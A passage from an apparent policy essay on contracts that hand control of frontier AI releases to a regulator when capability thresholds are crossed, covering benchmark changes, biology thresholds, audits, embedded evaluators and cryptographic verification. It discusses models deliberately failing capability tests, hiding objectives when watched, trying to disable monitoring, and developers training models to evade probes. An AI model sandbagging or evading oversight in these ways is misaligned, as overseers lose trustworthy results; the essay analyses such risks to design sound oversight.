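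A threshold defined relative to another model has the same problem. Suppose the contract had moved control when a new model reached twice the horizon of GPT-5. Opus 4.5 passed that threshold on the old suite, with 289 minutes against 276, but fell short on the new one, with 320 minutes against 428. When the suite changed, the developer would have lost control under the five-hour clause but regained it under this one.

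### What loan contracts did when LIBOR ended

Lenders faced a similar problem when they lost LIBOR, the interest rate on which they had based loans and other contracts worth trillions of dollars. LIBOR was an average of the rates at which large banks said they could borrow from one another. Banks had manipulated it, and by the end it was based on few real loans. Most of the dollar versions ended in June 2023.

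Many older LIBOR contracts provided only for a short interruption, such as a day on which nobody published the rate. Some fell back on the last published figure, which would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one for the rest of its term. The Alternative Reference Rates Committee, a group of banks and other firms that the Federal Reserve convened, recommended better wording. The new wording defined the events that would end the use of LIBOR, including a public statement by its regulator that the rate was no longer representative. It also listed replacements in order, starting with rates based on actual overnight lending against US government debt. Because those rates were usually lower than LIBOR, the wording added a fixed margin, which was about 0.26 percentage points for three-month LIBOR. In 2022 Congress passed a law to supply a replacement for contracts that had no workable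 fallback.

A capability trigger could follow the same pattern. The fallback would apply if the test's maintainer withdrew the test, declared it unreliable at the relevant level or failed to produce a result within a set time. The last is quite likely, because METR does not promise to measure every model and has listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a time horizon. The contract might name the maintainer's next version of the test as the first replacement, with the threshold converted by an agreed formula, then a second named test, and finally the judgment of a named panel.

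Converting an interest rate was easier than converting a capability threshold would be. The committee could compare years of daily figures for the old and new rates, whereas only 14 models have results on both of METR's suites. A small error in the margin would also have cost a borrower or lender a little money each month, while one in a threshold can give the whole decision to the wrong party.

The contract must also say who has control while the parties work through the fallbacks. If the developer keeps control, it gains from every delay and from any result too unclear to use, and it might even gain from a model that cheats too often to be scored. If the regulator takes control whenever there is no valid result, the developer has a strong reason to help produce one, but the regulator could hold up a harmless model by disputing the test. Parties who fear a dangerous release far more than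 a delayed product should probably accept the second arrangement, with a deadline for the regulator's objections.

### When the developer can rewrite the threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework it is free to rewrite, with version 3.0. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model that had reached a threshold. Version 3.0 drops that commitment when Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular reports about the risks of its models.

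One reason Anthropic gave was that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, because the science of evaluation could not settle the question. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and it doubted that one company could put the strongest safeguards in place alone. Finally, it argued that if a careful developer stopped by itself, less careful ones might just take the lead.

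The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show that measurement is difficult, but that difficulty does not by itself justify giving up the pause. Anthropic could instead have lowered the threshold or treated an unclear result as a positive one. The argument about competitors supports the change more strongly, and it would have applied even if the evaluations were perfect. A counterparty with a right to refuse the change might have accepted new tests but insisted on keeping the pause.

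California's SB 53 would not have prevented such a change. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, and the state then holds it to the new text. A contract that transfers control when a model reaches "the threshold in the developer's safety framework" has the same weakness unless it specifies a dated version of the framework.

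The parties could let the developer tighten its framework on its own but require the counterparty's consent to loosen it. Version 3.0 would have been hard to classify under that rule, because it added regular risk reports while weakening the promise to pause. In such cases, the contract could keep the old threshold in force until the counterparty agrees to the new one in writing.

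## Does a score over the threshold mean that the model is dangerous?

The score measures how the model performed on the test, but whether the model is dangerous depends on what people could do with it outside the test. Suppose the developer and the regulator have settled every dispute about the test, including its version, the harness and the number of attempts, and the records show that the model passed 60 per cent of the tasks against a threshold of 50. The judge can check the score by reading the records. The developer could accept it and still argue that nobody could use the model to cause serious harm.

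If the contract simply transfers control at a score of 50 per cent, arguing that the model is not dangerous won't stop the regulator from taking over. The clause is easy to enforce because nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous. When they signed, the parties in effect bet that models scoring above 50 per cent would usually be dangerous and those scoring below it would usually be safe.

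### Wind speed and hurricane damage

Insurers make a similar bet with catastrophe bonds. An insurer that fears a hurricane sells a bond to investors, who earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a hurricane that meets the bond's criteria strikes before the bond matures. The insurer uses the money they lose to pay claims.

A catastrophe bond might pay an insurer when the wind speed at named weather stations passes a set figure. The bond settles quickly because both sides can read the instruments within days and neither can change the wind. But a storm may flood a city while the wind stays just below the figure, and the insurer then has to pay the claims without money from the bond, a mismatch called basis risk. Jamaica had a $150 million bond whose payout depended on a storm's central air pressure, which is lower in stronger hurricanes. Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in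 July 2024, but its pressure had not fallen far enough for the bond to pay. The much stronger Hurricane Melissa triggered full payment in 2025.

A bond can instead pay out based on the insurer's actual losses. That removes most of the basis risk, but claims can take years to settle, and investors have to trust the insurer not to overpay claims at their expense. Many insurers choose these bonds anyway because a late payment is still useful to them.

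A regulator takes control to prevent a loss, so it can't wait for one to happen. A capability trigger is therefore always closer to a bond that pays out based on wind speed than to one that pays out based on actual losses. It is also harder to improve. After a hurricane, everyone can compare the wind with the damage and write a better bond next time. If a regulator withholds a model, nobody learns what harm it would have done. If a developer releases one and no attack follows, the model may have been safe, or the public may have been lucky.

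### Four scores for one threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes three kinds of automated test for this threshold. The first is a pair of long virology tasks in which the model plans how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. The second is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images. The third measures whether the model can design DNA that would get past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders.

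| Test | Cut-off for notable performance | Mythos 5 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | No |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.56 | Yes |
| DNA screening | Succeeds for all 10 pathogens on at least one screening method | 2 of 10 | No |

Control over Mythos 5 would have moved under a contract that used the Virology Capabilities Test, but not under one that used the DNA test. The wording of the threshold gives no reason to prefer either test, and it doesn't determine the cut-offs. The 0.221 cut-off, for example, compares the model with virologists, although the threshold is about helping people who are not virologists.

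The first virology task would have worked especially badly as a trigger. Two earlier and generally weaker models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, scored 0.82 and 0.81, so the regulator would have gained control over them but not over Mythos 5. Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 scored lower because it wrote shorter answers and often left out small steps that earn marks. It doesn't think the model lost any real ability, and that seems right. But a developer could apparently keep a model under 0.80 deliberately by training it to be brief.

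Anthropic doesn't rely on the cut-offs to decide whether a model has reached CB-1, which it admits is hard to say with full confidence. It treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 by default, because experts who tested the model found it strong and there was no compelling evidence to the contrary.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what the CB-1 threshold is about. Between June and August 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked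 without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4 per cent of people with AI and 18.8 per cent of those without it would succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

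Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Among people with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a contract transferred control once a model doubled a novice's chances of success, this result could not show whether the threshold had been met, because the interval includes both no help and more than double.

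The trial is still good evidence of basis risk. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar benchmarks, yet the models gave only modest help in the lab. CSIS compares the trial with a study of written work, in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Judged by the protocols alone, the models would have seemed far more dangerous than they did when people tried to grow cells.

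The novices may not have known enough to spot a wrong answer, which probably explains part of the difference. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Four in ten of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although they could have asked a model whether their cells looked healthy.

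The result applies to novices with four hours of training in using AI, and to models from mid-2025. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since newer tools make fewer errors in analyzing sequences and people are getting better at using AI. No published laboratory trial of this kind appears to have used models from 2026. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with human participants, but they produced only written plans, and Anthropic could not check whether the model's biological designs would work. A laboratory trial would also be too slow for most launches, since the one by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks to run and almost six months more to publish.

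### The June judgment on novel weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop such a weapon. With the model, the team must be able to go all the way from designing the agent to spreading it. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. It also stated that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

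The two statements are compatible, because a model can greatly speed up an expert team without replacing the expert. But they are close enough that the result depends on how one weighs the evidence.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, were each paired with someone skilled in using AI. Each team had 16 hours to design a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model might let generalists stand in for world-leading specialists on at least some tasks.

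Six teams is a very small sample, however. If all six had been equally good, at least two generalist teams would have beaten every specialist team about one time in five. The specialists also had the model, so the exercise didn't compare generalists using AI with specialists working without it, which is the comparison needed to justify the word "substitute".

Anthropic decided against CB-2 mainly because the model rarely had new ideas and showed poor judgment. The model tended to go along with whatever the user proposed, sometimes carrying out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. In a separate trial, five teams that each included a biologist with a doctorate used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave weight to its experience that AI does worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes a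 lot of expertise.

An outsider could have reached the opposite determination from the same evidence. A real weapons program would have months to repair the gaps that these teams left. Anthropic itself expects better harnesses and prompts to fix some of the model's weaknesses, such as invented citations and forgotten constraints. Its belief that AI does worse in real work is reasonable, but it comes from general experience, mostly with software, and a regulator could have given it less weight. Anthropic also assumes by default that a strong model has reached CB-1 unless compelling evidence shows otherwise, and the same default for CB-2 would probably have reversed the result.

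Anthropic probably had the better argument under the June wording of the threshold, which requires the model to fill the expert's place from beginning to end. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September successor, offers some support. Anthropic again placed that model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and the review finds it unlikely on the public evidence that the model had reached the threshold. But the review also objects that the decision rested on subjective grading by a handful of experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. It says one automated test probably gave the model too small a budget, with tokens worth about $50 against two or three hours of a scientist's time.

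Anthropic revised the threshold on May 26, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, and says the new wording more closely tracks the threat it worries about (Anthropic, 2026). A model must now provide more help to reach the threshold, but the weapon can be less destructive. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the revised "functionally substitute" wording and requires only that the potential damage be comparable to that of COVID-19.

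A regulator with a contract based on the April text could have quoted Anthropic's June finding about "significant" uplift almost word for word. The developer might still have won, but on quite different grounds. It would have had to argue that moderately resourced teams would gain less than well-resourced ones, or that the weapons would not be so much worse than COVID-19.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it describes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, so the determination made little practical difference. A developer that can respond to a close call with stronger safeguards has less reason to care whether a model crosses the threshold. If reaching CB-2 had transferred the release decision to a regulator, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to interpret "functionally substitute" narrowly, and the regulator would have had a strong reason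 to interpret it broadly.

### A number or a standard

The parties can write the trigger as a number, such as 0.80 on a named test, or as a broad standard like CB-2. A number is easier for a judge to apply, and it limits the power of whoever decides whether the trigger has been met, since nobody has to interpret a word like "significantly". Anthropic concedes that people may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment of risk, and a contract that relies on a standard leaves that disagreement for a court to resolve.

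Harmless models will sometimes score over the threshold, but the parties can decide beforehand how often they will accept this. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) recommend thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. The parties still have to choose a test on which more dangerous models score higher, because a margin of safety doesn't help when a model scores lower only because it writes shorter answers.

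People can apply a standard to evidence that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic dropped them in October 2024, saying that such tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Under a standard, a regulator could have disregarded the effect of short answers and given weight to the laboratory trial as well as the written protocols. A standard is also harder to game. It takes more work to apply, but only a few leading models come out each year, so a careful decision on each one is feasible.

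Drafters can narrow a standard without turning it into a score. For example, Version 3.4 explains in footnotes that a "small number" of specialists means hundreds, and that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. "Functionally substitute" has no such footnote, and most of the dispute over Mythos 5 would have been about those two words. A contract could define the phrase by an experiment in which generalists with the model compete against specialists who have only 2023 tools, and graders don't know which team wrote which plan. The experiment would need many more than six teams.

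The choice also depends on how closely the test resembles the harm. A hacker works entirely on computers, so a model that takes over a realistic replica network has done most of what the parties fear, and a numerical threshold is a fairly good guide. Biological tests leave out the materials, equipment and practical skill that an attacker would need, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that these matter a great deal. For biological weapons, a broad standard is probably worth the disputes it causes, at least until someone repeats that trial with newer models and enough participants to give a clear answer.

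## Can outsiders check results that the developer produces?

Suppose the developer reports that its new model passed 40 per cent of the hacking tasks, below the threshold of 50 per cent, and so keeps control of the release. A regulator that took no part in the testing could read the report closely, rescore the recorded runs, rerun the same test, or test the model afresh with its own tasks and elicitation. Each check needs more access and time than the one before, but can reveal faults that the earlier ones miss.

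### Four depths of checking

Someone who reads only the developer's report can check whether its conclusion follows from its results. METR did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the reviewers had also seen some non-public material. METR published an updated version to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reader still has to trust the figures, and could not tell from a well-written report if the developer had run a test five times and reported only the lowest score.

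The recorded runs contain the model's commands and the replies it received. An outsider who scores them again might find a success that the software missed, a password left in the instructions, or an attempt that ran out of tokens two steps from the login server. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring the same runs under different rules.

Outsiders need complete records, though, and must be able to get through them. After the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Even then, there was too much to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent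 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which the team said had much worse judgment than human researchers.

An outsider who reruns the test can expose a score that was lucky, invented, or taken from a different version of the model. A rerun also helps against selective reporting. In the earlier 50-task illustration, a developer that reported the lowest of five scores kept control of about two thirds of dangerous models. In a single new run on fresh tasks, about four in five of those models would score above the threshold. But a rerun repeats every weakness in the test's design. For example, if the developer stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens, the outsider's attempts will stop there too.

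Only fresh testing can show that the tasks were unsuitable or that better elicitation would have raised the score. OpenAI says that some outside teams use their own methods to test a particular ability. For GPT-5, these abilities included offensive hacking and planning for laboratory work. Fresh testing can find much that a developer missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from Redwood. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. They tested safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities, but a developer's hacking tests could have similar gaps.

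### The audit gap

A right to check results is of little use without the access needed to check them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use a five-level scale to compare the access that rules presuppose with the access that outside evaluators have. At the lowest level, an evaluator sees only the model's outputs. The second level adds the developer's documents, the third adds partial access to the model's internal workings, and the fourth adds full access to them. The top level is "state-embedded" access.

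For each of 21 laws and guidelines, the paper estimates the level of access that the accepted evidence implicitly assumes. It compares this with the highest level that evaluators such as AISI and METR could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. If the evaluators' level is lower, the difference is the "audit gap". The paper codes a gap amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators don't yet have at scale. It codes the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk amber and California's SB 53 red.

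The paper lists the same kinds of accepted evidence for both laws, and the difference in color comes from how Seth and Sankarapu read SB 53's provisions on catastrophic capability. They admit that the coding is partly normative, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal texts. The red code probably overstates the difficulty under SB 53, because that law mostly holds developers to their own published frameworks. The gap would matter much more under a contract that transferred control because of the capability itself.

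### Can a test show that an ability is absent?

To keep control, the developer has to claim that its model lacks the dangerous capability. In their table of claims and evidence, Seth and Sankarapu treat behavioral tests, which measure only what a model does, as enough to show that a capability is present, but not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. The table has no row for the absence of a capability, though elsewhere they include "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that behavioral tests can't support.

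The main argument against relying on test results is that a model which hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. This is very persuasive for hidden objectives, because a model with one may behave well whenever it thinks someone is watching. It is less persuasive for hacking ability. A model that fails to reach the login server usually fails because it lacks the skill or because the testers gave it poor tools. Its record would mislead a careful tester only if it failed deliberately and convincingly.

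Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and one dangerous model in ten would deliberately fail any test. Even if the test caught all the other dangerous models and never raised a false alarm, about 1.1 per cent of the models that failed it would still be dangerous. Adding tasks can't reduce that figure, so the argument does show that behavioral tests leave some doubt that more testing cannot remove. But the figure is well below the 10 per cent the parties started with, so a failure is still evidence that a model is not dangerous. The argument would be much stronger if capable models often failed on purpose, but the parties have no reliable estimate of how often they do.

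Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. In their pilot, a developer makes a narrow claim, such as that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making a biological weapon, and supports it in three ways:

- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request is of the kind it should refuse.
- Activation patching alters parts of that activity to find the components that the refusals depend on.
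- A comparison of the model before and after safety training checks that the pattern appeared during that training.

An independent body sets minimum scores beforehand. For example, the probe must correctly rank a pair of requests, one of each kind, at least 95 per cent of the time. An outside verifier then tries to reproduce the results on secure hardware, with a fixed limit on computing, and publishes the outcome even if the attempt fails.

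This would suit a dispute over safeguards, like the one about Fable 5, better than a dispute over capability. A probe learns from examples, and nobody has examples of a model using an ability it may not have. A probe for deception might still help by showing that a model was failing on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which such probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But a model that hides its hacking ability might differ internally from the examples in that experiment, and a developer could train a model so that the probe doesn't flag it. Seth and Sankarapu also expect only the simpler parts of the pilot to work today, on models much smaller than the leading ones.

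### Evaluators inside the company

Since Seth and Sankarapu measured the gap, some evaluators have gained much more access. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee. Sam Altman soon promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and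 the models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company generally tries to share these details, after an internal review, when there is a strong enough reason. The team also works apart from the rest of METR, including colleagues on other projects with Anthropic.

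METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

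METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In August, it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nevertheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

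Accenture's position is harder to defend. On September 18 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In December 2025 Accenture had already announced a joint business group with Anthropic, Claude training for about 30,000 of its staff, and plans to sell products built around Anthropic's programming tool. An evaluator whose parent company earns money by selling Claude has an obvious reason not to find it dangerous. Anthropic defends the arrangement partly by saying that the need is urgent. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal is also not exclusive,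 so other evaluators can examine the same models.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or human control over them. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

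OpenAI calls this a first phase focused on alignment and safeguards. None of the four organizations is assigned to check a hacking or biology score. Apollo's work could still help with checking one, because a model that undermines its overseers might also fail a test on purpose.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. Under these terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning that the company stands behind the statement. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

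The attestation rule could work in a contract because a judge can use a signed attestation as evidence. She would have trouble establishing what an engineer said over lunch and whether the engineer spoke for the company. OpenAI decides whether to sign, but a contract could let the judge count a refusal against the developer.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; redactions in fixed categories |
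| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Evaluations, attacks on models, alignment and safeguards | Terms still unsettled when Anthropic announced the deal |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Attempts by models to undermine training or control | Two reports, subject to redactions and the attestation rule |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
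| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest training run; internal monitoring | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

### Independence and editorial control

More than 100 researchers and practitioners described the conditions under which they would regard embedded evaluators as credible in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18. They ask for evaluators who control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer and receive no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each developer to host several organizations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods and access, be able to speak directly to the company's board, and be protected from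 retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. Their access should match that of highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the letter's conditions, although the letter makes no exception for a model's architecture. Faculty's arrangement does not, because Accenture plainly does other significant business with Anthropic. The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but it appeared on the same day as the deal.

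OpenAI's agreements fall further short on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The pre-approved list matters if a test result is meant to trigger a transfer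 of authority, because the engineer who knows that the test used a poor harness may not be on it.

The companies had wanted more control over publication than they got. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, largely because they feared losing trade secrets. By October 8 Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text and said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major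 redactions.

Formal rights may not be enough if an evaluator depends on being invited back. METR and Redwood edited their report on the Hugging Face break-in for structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said the report had otherwise lost nothing important to its conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. An evaluator whose findings could end a developer's authority over a model's deployment would feel that pressure much more strongly.

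### A right to report

None of the published terms lets an evaluator delay or stop a release. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The important difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that the bank doesn't choose and that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic may still release it.

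GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating serious findings. Escalation might mean telling the board, which can overrule management but is still part of the developer. Outsiders become involved only if a law or contract attaches a consequence to the report. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require assessors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

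A private contract could make the evaluator's finding the trigger for transferring control. The judge would need the evidence behind it, including parts the public can't see. Apollo might publicly report that a model had tried to disable its monitoring, while the transcript that proved it was redacted. Readers might reasonably trust Apollo, but a developer about to lose control would demand to challenge the proof. The contract should therefore let the evaluator give the unredacted record to the judge in confidence.

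### Which reports deserve an audit?

Thorough checking takes money and time, and it exposes secrets. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the economist Robert Townsend studied when such checks are worth paying for. In his model, one party learns how a venture turned out, and the other can find out only by paying for an audit. The contract specifies which of the first party's reports lead to an audit.

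In a simplified loan, a borrower owes $100. If he pays in full, the lender has no reason to look at his accounts. If he says he has only $60, the lender pays for an inspection and takes whatever he has. If the contract let him pay less without an inspection, he would always claim to be poor. Every report that goes unchecked must therefore lead to the same payment.

Under a capability trigger, a report of "no dangerous capability" most needs checking, because it lets the developer keep control. A developer loses control by admitting that its model is dangerous, so it has little reason to make that admission falsely, and the regulator can usually accept it without an audit. If an unchecked claim of safety were enough to keep control, the developer would always make one. By Townsend's reasoning, the developer should keep control only after an audit, and control should pass to the regulator if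 no audit takes place. Developers' own frameworks instead leave the decision with the developer, and outsiders check what it allows them to check.

The loan example probably understates the cost of auditing developers. Lenders audit only the few borrowers who don't repay, but developers would probably report most models as safe, and the regulator would have to audit nearly all of them. The regulator may still be able to afford this because only a few leading models appear each year. Time is the tighter constraint, since work like Apollo's four months at OpenAI would not fit into the three weeks before a launch. That is a good reason to have evaluators inside the company before the developer reports its score.

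Townsend also assumes that an audit reveals the truth, while a capability audit may miss it. This limits how much the parties can save by auditing only some reports, chosen at random, and punishing the false ones. Suppose that keeping control of a dangerous model is worth G to the developer and that a developer caught lying loses control and pays a penalty F. Let p be the chance of an audit and d the chance that an audit finds the ability. Honesty is the better choice for the developer only if

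p × d ≥ G / (G + F)

If control is worth $500 million to the developer and the penalty is $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, deterring a lie would require a 99.8 per cent chance of catching it. With a penalty of $1.5 billion, a 25 per cent chance would be enough. The regulator could achieve that by auditing half of the reports if its audits found a hidden ability half the time. If they found it only one time in five, even auditing every report would not deter a lie.

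Penalties can't deter a developer that sincerely believes the result of a bad test, so the regulator should choose some audits by how surprising the result is. It should check a model that programs much better than its predecessor but scores lower at hacking, one that scores just below the threshold, or one whose developer recently changed the test harness. It should also choose some audits at random, because a developer that knew exactly which results looked suspicious could try to avoid producing them.

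## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove a result?

Checking a developer's result usually requires one side to hand over something it wants to protect. The regulator's testers could ask for a copy of the model, but the developer won't part with its weights. The testers could send their hacking tasks to the developer, which might then train its next model to fail them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluators' secrets particularly badly. The judge also has no reason to trust either side's computers.

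### Fixing the model and the test in advance

A cryptographic commitment locks in a file's contents without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

Before testing, the developer gives the judge the fingerprint of the model's weights, and the testers give her the fingerprint of their tasks, harness and scoring rules. Neither side can then swap in another version without her noticing. If someone could guess the contents of a file, its owner adds a long random number before hashing it, so nobody can confirm the guess.

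### Proving a computation without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show, without revealing anything about the weights, that the committed model gave certain outputs on the tasks. A commitment alone doesn't show that anyone ran the model on them.

Running a language model mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that table A times table B gives table C. A checker can choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

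A(Br) = Cr

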